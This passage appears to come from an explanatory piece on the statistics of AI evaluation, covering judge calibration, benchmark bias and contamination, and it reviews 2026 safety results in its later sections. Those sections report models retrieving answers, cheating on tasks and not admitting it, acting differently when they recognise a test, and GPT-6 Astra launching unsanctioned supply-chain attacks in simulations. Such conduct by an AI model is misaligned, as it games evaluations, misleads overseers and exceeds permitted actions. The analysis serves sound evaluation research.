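With PPI++, using the judge improves the precision of the pass rate estimate about as much as 90 extra human labels would. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the improvement would be equivalent to at most 120 extra labels, because the judge's correlation with the humans is only 0.61.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard estimator from such data has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best λ. They simulated sets of 2,000 outputs, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

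They also used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, and they used a random tenth of those votes for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were on average 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

The comparison favors PPI++, but it leaves out the interval from the human labels alone. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 labels in each calibration set would give a 90% interval about 25 points wide. The two judges were weak on these data, with estimated values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, and there is no sign that their marks made the result more precise. In theory, PPI++ is never worse than the human labels alone when samples are large, but this may not hold with 45 labels. To tell whether the judge saved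 any labeling, a team would also need to calculate the human-only interval.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

In large samples, no unbiased method is more precise than PPI++, so improving on its precision requires accepting some bias or using more information about the outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does both.

They start from *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels most probable. In large samples this is as precise as PPI++, but with few human labels it can give implausible error rates for the judge. They therefore calculate a 75% Bayesian interval for each error rate from the calibration set, with a uniform prior, and search only within those intervals. For example, if the judge caught 70 of 100 failures, they would search only specificities between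 about 64% and 75%.

On real data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Collecting about 10% more human labels would have a similar effect. A second version divides the outputs into groups by how confident the judge was and estimates error rates separately for each group. It reduced the squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

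The constrained method can be biased. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version in which the team sets the error rates to fixed values. If those values are wrong, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, so the unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate. When failures are rare, a wrong value for the judge's false-alarm rate biases the estimate most. The analysis doesn't cover intervals calculated from the same labels that the estimate uses, although the experiments suggest that they work well. For now, the method is easier to justify when a team wants a single best estimate than when it has to guarantee a confidence interval.

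### When the calibration set differs from the test set

PPI's advantage depends on the calibration set being a random sample of the outputs the team wants to evaluate. Suppose the true pass rate is 80%, so the judge passes 78% of the test outputs, but the team built the calibration set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs. Humans pass 50% of the calibration set and the judge passes 60%. PPI gives 50% + 78% − 60% = 68%, and PPI++ with a λ of 0.52 gives 59%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 − 0.30)/0.6 = 80%, which is correct.

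Rogan–Gladen works here because it requires only the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. PPI requires the average difference between the judge's marks and the human marks to be the same, and that difference normally changes with the share of good outputs. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a true pass rate of 50% in the test set and rates from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

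They argue that this kind of shift is common. Human labels are expensive, so a team may collect them once and reuse them as new outputs arrive in batches with different pass rates. The judge and its prompt stay the same, so its error rates may too.

But the error rates can change even if the judge does not. Suppose the new batch contains longer answers, and the judge's sensitivity on them is 0.8 instead of 0.9. At a true rate of 50%, the judge now passes 55% of outputs. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives 42%, and PPI with an old random calibration set gives 45%. Rogan–Gladen is further from the true rate because it divides the 5-point drop in the judge's pass rate by J.

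If a known feature such as length affects the judge, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate and then averaging the results. This works only if every group has enough human labels, and it can't correct for a feature that nobody recorded.

### Sharing one calibration set between models

If the judge's error rates depend only on whether an output is good, a team could label one model's outputs and use the results to correct every other model's score. For a two-model comparison, this would halve the labelling cost. The specificity then cancels out of the difference between models A and B:

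Estimated difference = (judged rate of A − judged rate of B) / J

However, the judge may not treat both models alike. Fiedler works out the bias in A's corrected rate when the error rates come from B's outputs:

Bias = [θ_A × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − θ_A) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] / J_B

Suppose both models have a true pass rate of 50%, and the judge has a specificity of 0.70 on both but a sensitivity of 0.85 on A's outputs and 0.90 on B's. The raw judged rates are then 57.5% for A and 60% for B. Correcting both rates with B's calibration set divides the gap between them by J_B = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.6, which widens the false gap from 2.5 to 4.2 points. If J_B were 0.2, the same mismatch in sensitivity would produce a corrected gap of 12.5 points.

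PPI++ can't avoid this amplification by sharing a calibration set between models. When the labels are for a different model's outputs, λ affects the estimate's bias as well as its variance. The judged rates of two models differ by J times the difference in their true rates, so the estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J. Fiedler shows that with this value the PPI++ formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

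In simulations with a true gap of 5 points between two models, Fiedler first kept the difference in J at 0.05 and varied the judge's overall quality. With shared calibration, Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true gap too rarely even for moderately good judges, and even less often as J fell. Fiedler then fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the correction with shared calibration had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected judged difference. PPI++ with a separate calibration set for each model stayed close to its stated coverage throughout.

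### The MMLU-Pro comparison

Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two small models for which Mistral Large's J differed so much in biology. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set and the rest formed the test set. The shared correction used labels for Qwen alone, as if Gemma were a newer model and there were no budget for labelling its answers.

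In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points better on the test questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibration shared | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |
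| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, and the true difference was well outside the interval. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similar result of −21.8 points. The error arose mainly because sensitivity differed between the two models being graded. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

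The raw difference already had the wrong sign before the shared calibration that Fiedler describes as reversing it. The calibration divided that difference by Qwen's J of 0.38, which nearly tripled it. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so a shared Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix a comparison in which the judge's bias has put the wrong model ahead.

PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead, and three of its four biology intervals across the two judges missed the true value. Fiedler takes this as evidence that no method is safe with such a poor judge, but it may instead reflect an unlucky split of the questions. On Gemma's answers, J was only 0.09, which makes λ about 0.05, so the PPI++ estimate of 81% for Gemma is almost entirely its pass rate on the calibration questions. Gemma's pass rate on the test questions was 77%. All four intervals depend on the same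 random split, so the three misses are not independent. Repeating the split many times would show whether the coverage is really poor.

The mathematics results are more worrying for teams that check whether their judge's J differs between models before sharing a correction. This was the subject in which neither judge's J clearly differed between the two models, which were almost tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Separate PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth.

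The difference between two raw pass rates can also be accurate by luck. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true rates were 33% and 31%. The estimated difference of 2.5 points was very close to the true 2.6 because both rates were 39 points too high and the errors cancelled. In engineering, where they did not cancel, the same judge's scores showed a lead of 9.3 points when the true lead was 1.2, and the shared correction raised the estimate to 20.8.

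### When is reuse defensible?

Lee and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for reuse than they may seem, because neither of their tests checks whether error rates measured on one model hold for another. Their simulation of a shift between calibration and test sets kept the judge's error rates constant by design, and their Chatbot Arena test drew each model's calibration set from its own comparisons. Fiedler's results show that error rates may not hold across models, but they cover only two models and two judges, too few to show how often this happens.

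Fiedler recommends first measuring J on each model and checking that an interval for the difference in J includes zero, but considers this check necessary rather than sufficient. The mathematics results show why. A stricter check is to put the largest plausible differences in sensitivity and specificity into the bias formula and see whether the resulting bias is small compared with the gap the team wants to report.

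This check can require more human labels than reuse saves. Suppose a team uses the judge from the running example and wants to keep the bias below 2 points for models that pass about half their items. Even if the specificities are identical, the team has to show that the two sensitivities differ by less than 2.4 points. That takes about 1,200 good outputs from each model, so reviewers would have to label about 2,400 outputs per model. With that many human labels, the team could measure the difference between the models to within 2.8 points without the judge.

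Reuse therefore makes most sense when one check can serve many later evaluations, such as weekly tests of one model whose pass rate changes but whose style does not. It may also be good enough to detect a 20-point gap if the judge has a high J. For a close contest between models from different developers, each model needs its own random calibration set, and PPI++ is the better way to use those sets. If J is very low for either model, the team should rely on the human labels and report how few there are.

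## Which errors does a confidence interval leave out?

If a team repeats an evaluation with new items and new runs, the pass rate varies by chance, and a confidence interval measures how much. It leaves out *systematic error*, or *bias*, which pushes every repetition in the same direction. A wrong answer key, an unsuitable time limit, unrepresentative questions and lenient judges can all cause it.

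Let r be the measured pass rate, m its average over many repetitions and θ the true value. The total error, r − θ, is the sum of a random part, r − m, and a bias, m − θ. Squaring the sum and averaging over repetitions removes the cross term, because r − m averages zero. That leaves

Mean squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose a 500-item test has an expected score of 80%, but the true rate is 75%, so the bias is 5 points. The standard error is 1.8 points, which gives a variance of 3.2, compared with a squared bias of 25. The typical error, the square root of their sum, is 5.3 points. Quadrupling the test to 2,000 items halves the standard error but reduces the typical error only to 5.1 points. The 95% interval contains the true rate about a fifth of the time with 500 items and almost never with 2,000, because the larger test narrows the interval but still centers it near 80%.

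If the team can put limits on the bias, it can widen the interval to include them. For example, if the score may be up to 5 points too high but not too low, an interval of 76.5% to 83.5% becomes 71.5% to 83.5%. The limits have to come from other evidence, such as an audit of the items.

### Faulty items

Programming benchmarks usually grade a solution by running tests on it, and those tests can be too strict or too loose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

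In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with another function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task was to fix a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If all 82 were impossible, a model could score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The audit was also much more likely to find strict tests than loose ones, because a loose test tends to pass incorrect solutions, which keeps the task out of the audited group. Auditing a random sample that includes passed tasks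 would give a fairer estimate of both faults.

Strict tests lower scores and loose tests raise them, but the two effects rarely cancel. Suppose that the tests for 10 of 100 items reject every solution, the tests for another 10 accept every solution, and these faults are unrelated to difficulty. A model that can solve 80% of the items loses 8 points to the strict tests and gains 2 from the loose ones, so it scores 74%. A model that can solve 20% loses 2 and gains 8, so it scores 26%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48, just as it would with a judge whose J is 0.8.

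Mathematics benchmarks have faulty items too. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the old version. Some errors may not have affected the answer, in which case the score would have been higher.

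### Scoring 80% on a test with 30% broken tasks

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that advice in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, working separately with five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

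Yet the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models could never pass broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 73% by the agents' count of those tasks, or 66% by the engineers'.

Loose tests explain part of the difference, because a model can pass them with an incomplete solution. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. If those tasks are not counted as impossible, the limit rises to about 77% by the agents' count or 75% by the engineers'. Even if the best model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with some other fault by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

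Some of those tasks may have been less broken than the reviewers thought. A model can also guess an unstated function name from the conventions in the surrounding code, or it may already know the official solution and so use the exact names that a strict test demands. If it knows the solution, its prior knowledge raises the score while the strict test lowers it. These two biases partly cancel, so the score can look plausible even though it measures programming ability badly.

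### Contamination

*Contamination* occurs when a model has learned a test's questions or answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its tasks come from public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce an official fix or specific details of a problem description for some tasks.

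That proves exposure, but not how much it raised scores. A better indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all of them only because of contamination, they inflated its score by 6.2 points. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that version 4.1 of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't explicitly ask for. Lucky guesses may explain some of the other 30, and contamination could also have helped on ordinary tasks, so 6.2 points is only a rough estimate.

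A model can also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. According to Hyrax (2026), the programming-assistant company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access.

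If the 63% refers to the run that scored 87.1%, the model retrieved the fix on tasks worth about 55 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when internet access was restricted. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, so counting retrieved answers would greatly exaggerate the bias. The 14-point drop may also be a little too high an estimate, because restricting the internet blocks documentation that a programmer could legitimately use.

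Keeping some items private makes contamination easier to detect. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a reasoning benchmark from Meta, has 615 public problems and 205 private ones. If a later model does unusually well on the public problems compared with the private ones, it may have trained on the public ones. With pass/fail marks and pass rates near 80%, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of 3.2 points. The check would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 9 points and would often miss a smaller one.

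FrontierMath Erdős, from Epoch AI, is a set of 68 mathematics problems that had no known solution in August 2026. For each later comparison, Epoch AI can remove the problems that someone solved before a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have learned the answers. This leaves the problems that stayed unsolved the longest. Scores on them can be compared between models, but not with earlier scores on all 68.

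### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day in September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two *harnesses*, the scaffolds that connect a model to a test.

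The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations so they fit in its memory.

Each score is the highest across six settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the other, so the harness alone made a difference of about 36 points. The harness also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other.

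The 62.7% estimates how well Astra plays through an interface shared by all models, and the 99.9% estimates how well it plays with its developer's own memory features. Each can be an unbiased estimate of its own quantity, but using one in place of the other introduces bias. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra was 62.7%.

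OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do.

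That is a good argument if the aim is to predict how the model will perform in those products. ARC Prize argues that a common interface is fairer for comparing models, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. But a common interface can still favour one model if its developer trained it to work in a similar way. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

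Smaller technical choices also affect scores. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified altered the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also ran open models through different hosting companies and got different scores on the science test GPQA-Diamond, partly because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if it still failed after up to three retries. The resulting confidence interval describes the model and its host together, and adding questions would not separate their effects.

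### When a model recognises a test

Some models write that they are probably being tested, and they may then behave differently. In the reasoning OpenAI published for the SWE-bench Verified task with the unstated parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior," and it added the parameter. It might not have done so for a user who hadn't asked for the parameter. One transcript can't show how often this happens, or whether the model would have written the same code without expecting a test.

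The possible bias is most serious in safety tests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests when it recognises a test and to 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test requests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If it mistakes only 5% of real requests for a test, its failure rate in use is 9.6%. With 10,000 test requests, the standard error would be below 0.2 points, but the estimate would still be almost 7 points too low.

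The same error also distorts comparisons between models. If a new version recognises 95% of the test requests and is otherwise unchanged, its measured failure rate falls to 1.5%. The new version appears about twice as safe, although users would see no improvement.

A team can look for this bias by writing two versions of each request, one with obvious signs of a test and one that resembles real use, and comparing the results pair by pair. A clear difference shows that the signs affect behaviour. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they don't, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

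### Do the items measure the named ability?

A test with correct answers, fair conditions and no leaked items can still measure something other than the ability it is named for. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the intended interpretation of a score. A "scientific reasoning" test made up only of factual questions may measure factual recall precisely, but a high score on it is little evidence that a model can design an experiment.

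*Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for an ability if the ability exists and differences in it *cause* differences in scores. A correlation between the ability and the scores isn't enough. If the top-scoring models on a programming test are the ones that trained on the website its questions came from, their scores may be stable and still reflect memorization.

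Researchers use several kinds of evidence to judge a test's validity. Experts can check whether its items cover the whole ability it is meant to measure. Its scores should correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities. They should also predict results outside the test, such as how useful a programming assistant is to developers. Each check has weaknesses. For example, scores on two programming tests built from the same public code could correlate strongly because models have memorised both tests.

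### What item response models can and cannot reveal

*Item response models* estimate the ability of each AI system and the properties of each item from the same table of marks. The mixed model from NIST's researchers is a simple example. A common extension is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a(β − b)

where p is the probability of passing, β is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones.

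Suppose two systems have abilities of 0 and 2, and an item has a difficulty of 1. If a is 1, they pass it 27% and 73% of the time. If a is 0.1, they pass it 48% and 52% of the time, so passing the item is only weak evidence of ability. If a is −1, the weaker system passes more often. A negative a, like extreme difficulty, can be a sign that the answer key is wrong.

Item response models can also adjust for missing results and differences between judges. Patel and colleagues fitted a version for partial credit, with an extra term for each of five judges. The judges' leniency differed by up to 8.2 points. But the five terms must add up to zero, so the model measures each judge only against the other four. If all five were too lenient by the same amount, the items would look easier instead.

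Contamination can go unnoticed in a similar way. An item that all the models have memorised looks easy, whereas if only one model has memorised it, that model's pass may be surprising given its ability.

These statistical models can show whether a group of benchmarks measures several abilities or mostly one. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A single general factor explained much of what the benchmarks had in common, and larger models tended to score higher on it. The benchmarks' names only partly explained the remaining patterns. Flexible versions of the statistical model could fit the data well even when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random.

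They then ranked the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in that group. The order at the very top therefore depends heavily on the scoring method. The new order may not be right, since it relies on the statistical model's assumptions.

Nor can the marks show what the general factor is. Suppose that ability in mathematics and ability in programming have a correlation of 0.64. They could be two separate abilities that developers tend to improve together. Or each could consist of a general ability g and a specific ability s:

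ability = 0.8g + 0.6s

If g and the two specific abilities are independent and each has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.8, which is again 0.64. Both explanations predict the same pattern of marks, so a larger test can't show which is correct. The common factor could even be familiarity with benchmark questions.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to change something other than the number of items. They could train two versions of a model, one with benchmark-like questions and one without, and test both on the benchmarks and on unfamiliar work. If the first version scores higher on the benchmarks but does no better at the work, the extra points probably reflect familiarity with the questions.

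## How do published results stand up to these checks?

Several safety results published in 2026 rest on very few observations: ten attempts at one simulated attack, five very long tasks, and nine participants who succeeded in a laboratory trial. Another has hundreds of runs, but a language model generated the situations. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know what quantity it estimates, how many independent observations it has, and which published claims are consistent with its interval.

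### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an AI agent has to complete a 32-step takeover of a company network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

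Each result estimates the chance that one version completes this simulation when it starts with access to the network and has a budget of 100 million tokens. The Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the newer one. Both intervals account only for random variation between attempts. A claim about company networks in general would rest on a sample of one network, however many times AISI runs the simulation.

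One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, so that claim holds up. AISI limits the claim to small, weakly defended networks because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The claim that the newer version is better has much weaker support. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37. If the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each version would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version to reach 80% power.

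A second simulation, Cooling Tower, adds some evidence. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version never did. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, an exact test combining both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer version is probably better, but the completions alone don't establish that.

The number of steps completed gives more information than a pass or a fail. The earlier Mythos version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the steps of one attempt form a cluster, since an agent that gets stuck at step 10 usually misses the later ones too. AISI's charts show the range from each model's lowest attempt to its highest, which is not a confidence interval. For normally distributed results, this range is on average about one and a half times as wide with 15 attempts as with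 five. Some models had 15 attempts at small token budgets and five at large ones, so their bands could narrow at the large budgets even if the models were no more consistent there.

Small differences also appear in AISI's shorter tests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks, "ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%". These percentages and those given for two other models are consistent with a total of 105 marks, possibly from 21 tasks run five times each. With that total, GPT-5.5 would lead by three marks, which is not statistically significant.

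In a later AISI simulation, the difference between models was large enough to establish with a few attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs of Zero Energy, a network with stronger security, and that GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, comparing its two failures with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give a p-value of 0.01.

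The 12 successes have a Wilson interval of 76% to 100%, but this applies to an easier task than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The comparison with Sol still holds if Sol had the same advantage.

### Time horizons of 16 hours or more

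METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b × log₂(H / t)

H is the model's *time horizon*, the task length t at which p is 50%, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model that uses human working time as a proxy for difficulty. With an H of 16 hours and a b of 0.6, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours.

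METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons have doubled roughly every four months since late 2024, so the interval spans about 11 months of progress.

The range is wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. Even if a model solved all five every time, its success rate on tasks of that length could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/5)), if the five are treated as a random sample of such tasks. Five perfect results would therefore barely show that the horizon exceeds 16 hours. The fitted curve also uses the shorter tasks, but the estimate then depends on whether success falls with task length as the curve assumes. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The results still support a horizon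 above roughly 8.5 hours on tasks like METR's.

AISI estimates its own horizons for security tasks and has the same shortage of long tasks. It uses a stricter success threshold of 80%, but only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, which puts the lower confidence limit on its success rate at 61%. It would need to solve 14 long tasks on every attempt to support a rate above 80% from those tasks alone. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because the models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

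In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for these security horizons. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determines the trend. This check doesn't test whether the stated task lengths are accurate. AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks, and if those tasks are easier than their stated lengths suggest, the horizons of all the strongest models are too high.

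The scoring rule can matter more than the sample. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. Another way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, a much wider spread than the interval for Mythos Preview.

Someone who wants to delegate work should probably use 11.3 hours, because a task isn't finished if the model cheated on it. But a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so this figure can understate its ability, and a risk assessor may want the whole range. The problem extends beyond Sol. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

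### A laboratory trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory procedures with or without help from language models. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the series, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet.

The quantity to estimate is the effect of access to these models on the completion rate of people like the participants. The sample size is therefore the number of participants, regardless of how many questions they asked a model. Access lowered the completion rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, and an interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9.

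So the trial does not show that the models were useless. If the true rate without them was 6.6%, the results are compatible with the models having doubled it. The trial would have had 80% power only if the models had raised the rate to about 22%. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take more than 300 people in each group.

The trial can rule out a very large effect. The Wilson interval for the group with models has an upper limit of 12.6%, so these models did not enable most novices to complete the work. This conclusion holds whether or not the groups differ significantly.

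Analysing single procedures instead of the whole series gives more successes to compare. In an analysis that pooled the procedures, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical procedure by 1.4, with a 95% Bayesian interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the interval includes the possibility of no benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is more useful for planning another trial than for settling the question. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial's intervals don't cover the effect of the stronger models released since.

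### Unrequested attacks in simulated exercises

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at AISI tested what OpenAI's models do when they are stuck on a security exercise and seem to have internet access, in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). Other language models simulated the environment, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked a party outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

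A language model wrote 100 scenarios for the test. The researchers set aside the ten that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing, and used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly. They ran each scenario five times, which gives 450 runs per model for the 90, or 500 for all 100. Neither total gives both percentages exactly, so a few runs are probably missing.

Five runs of one scenario are a cluster, and the intervals depend on how similar they are. Assuming 450 runs per model:

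| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective sample size | Astra | Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 25% to 34% | 4% to 9% | 18 to 28 points |
| 0.5 | 150 | 23% to 37% | 3% to 11% | 15 to 31 points |
| 1 | 90 | 21% to 39% | 3% to 13% | 12 to 34 points |

The difference between Astra and Sol is clear even in the bottom row, where five runs count as one. It would also remain clear if the headline figure included the ten scenarios chosen for Astra's bad behaviour. Astra attacked in 26 of the 50 runs of those scenarios, so removing them from a total of 500 runs would lower its rate only to about 27%.

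The comparison between Sol and GPT-5.5 is weaker because GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. If it made no attacks in 50 independent runs, for example, the upper limit on its attack rate would be 5.8%, close to Sol's rate. The results therefore support a rise from Sol to Astra more strongly than a steady rise across all three models.

The 29.2% comes from scenarios designed around situations likely to bring out attacks, and AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block them. It therefore doesn't measure how often Astra's ordinary tasks end in an attack. Within these scenarios, though, the rate may be too low, because some runs reached their length limit at an earlier stage of an attack.

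The set-up also affected the rate. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs and always received the same automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, so the result applies to agents working without supervision.

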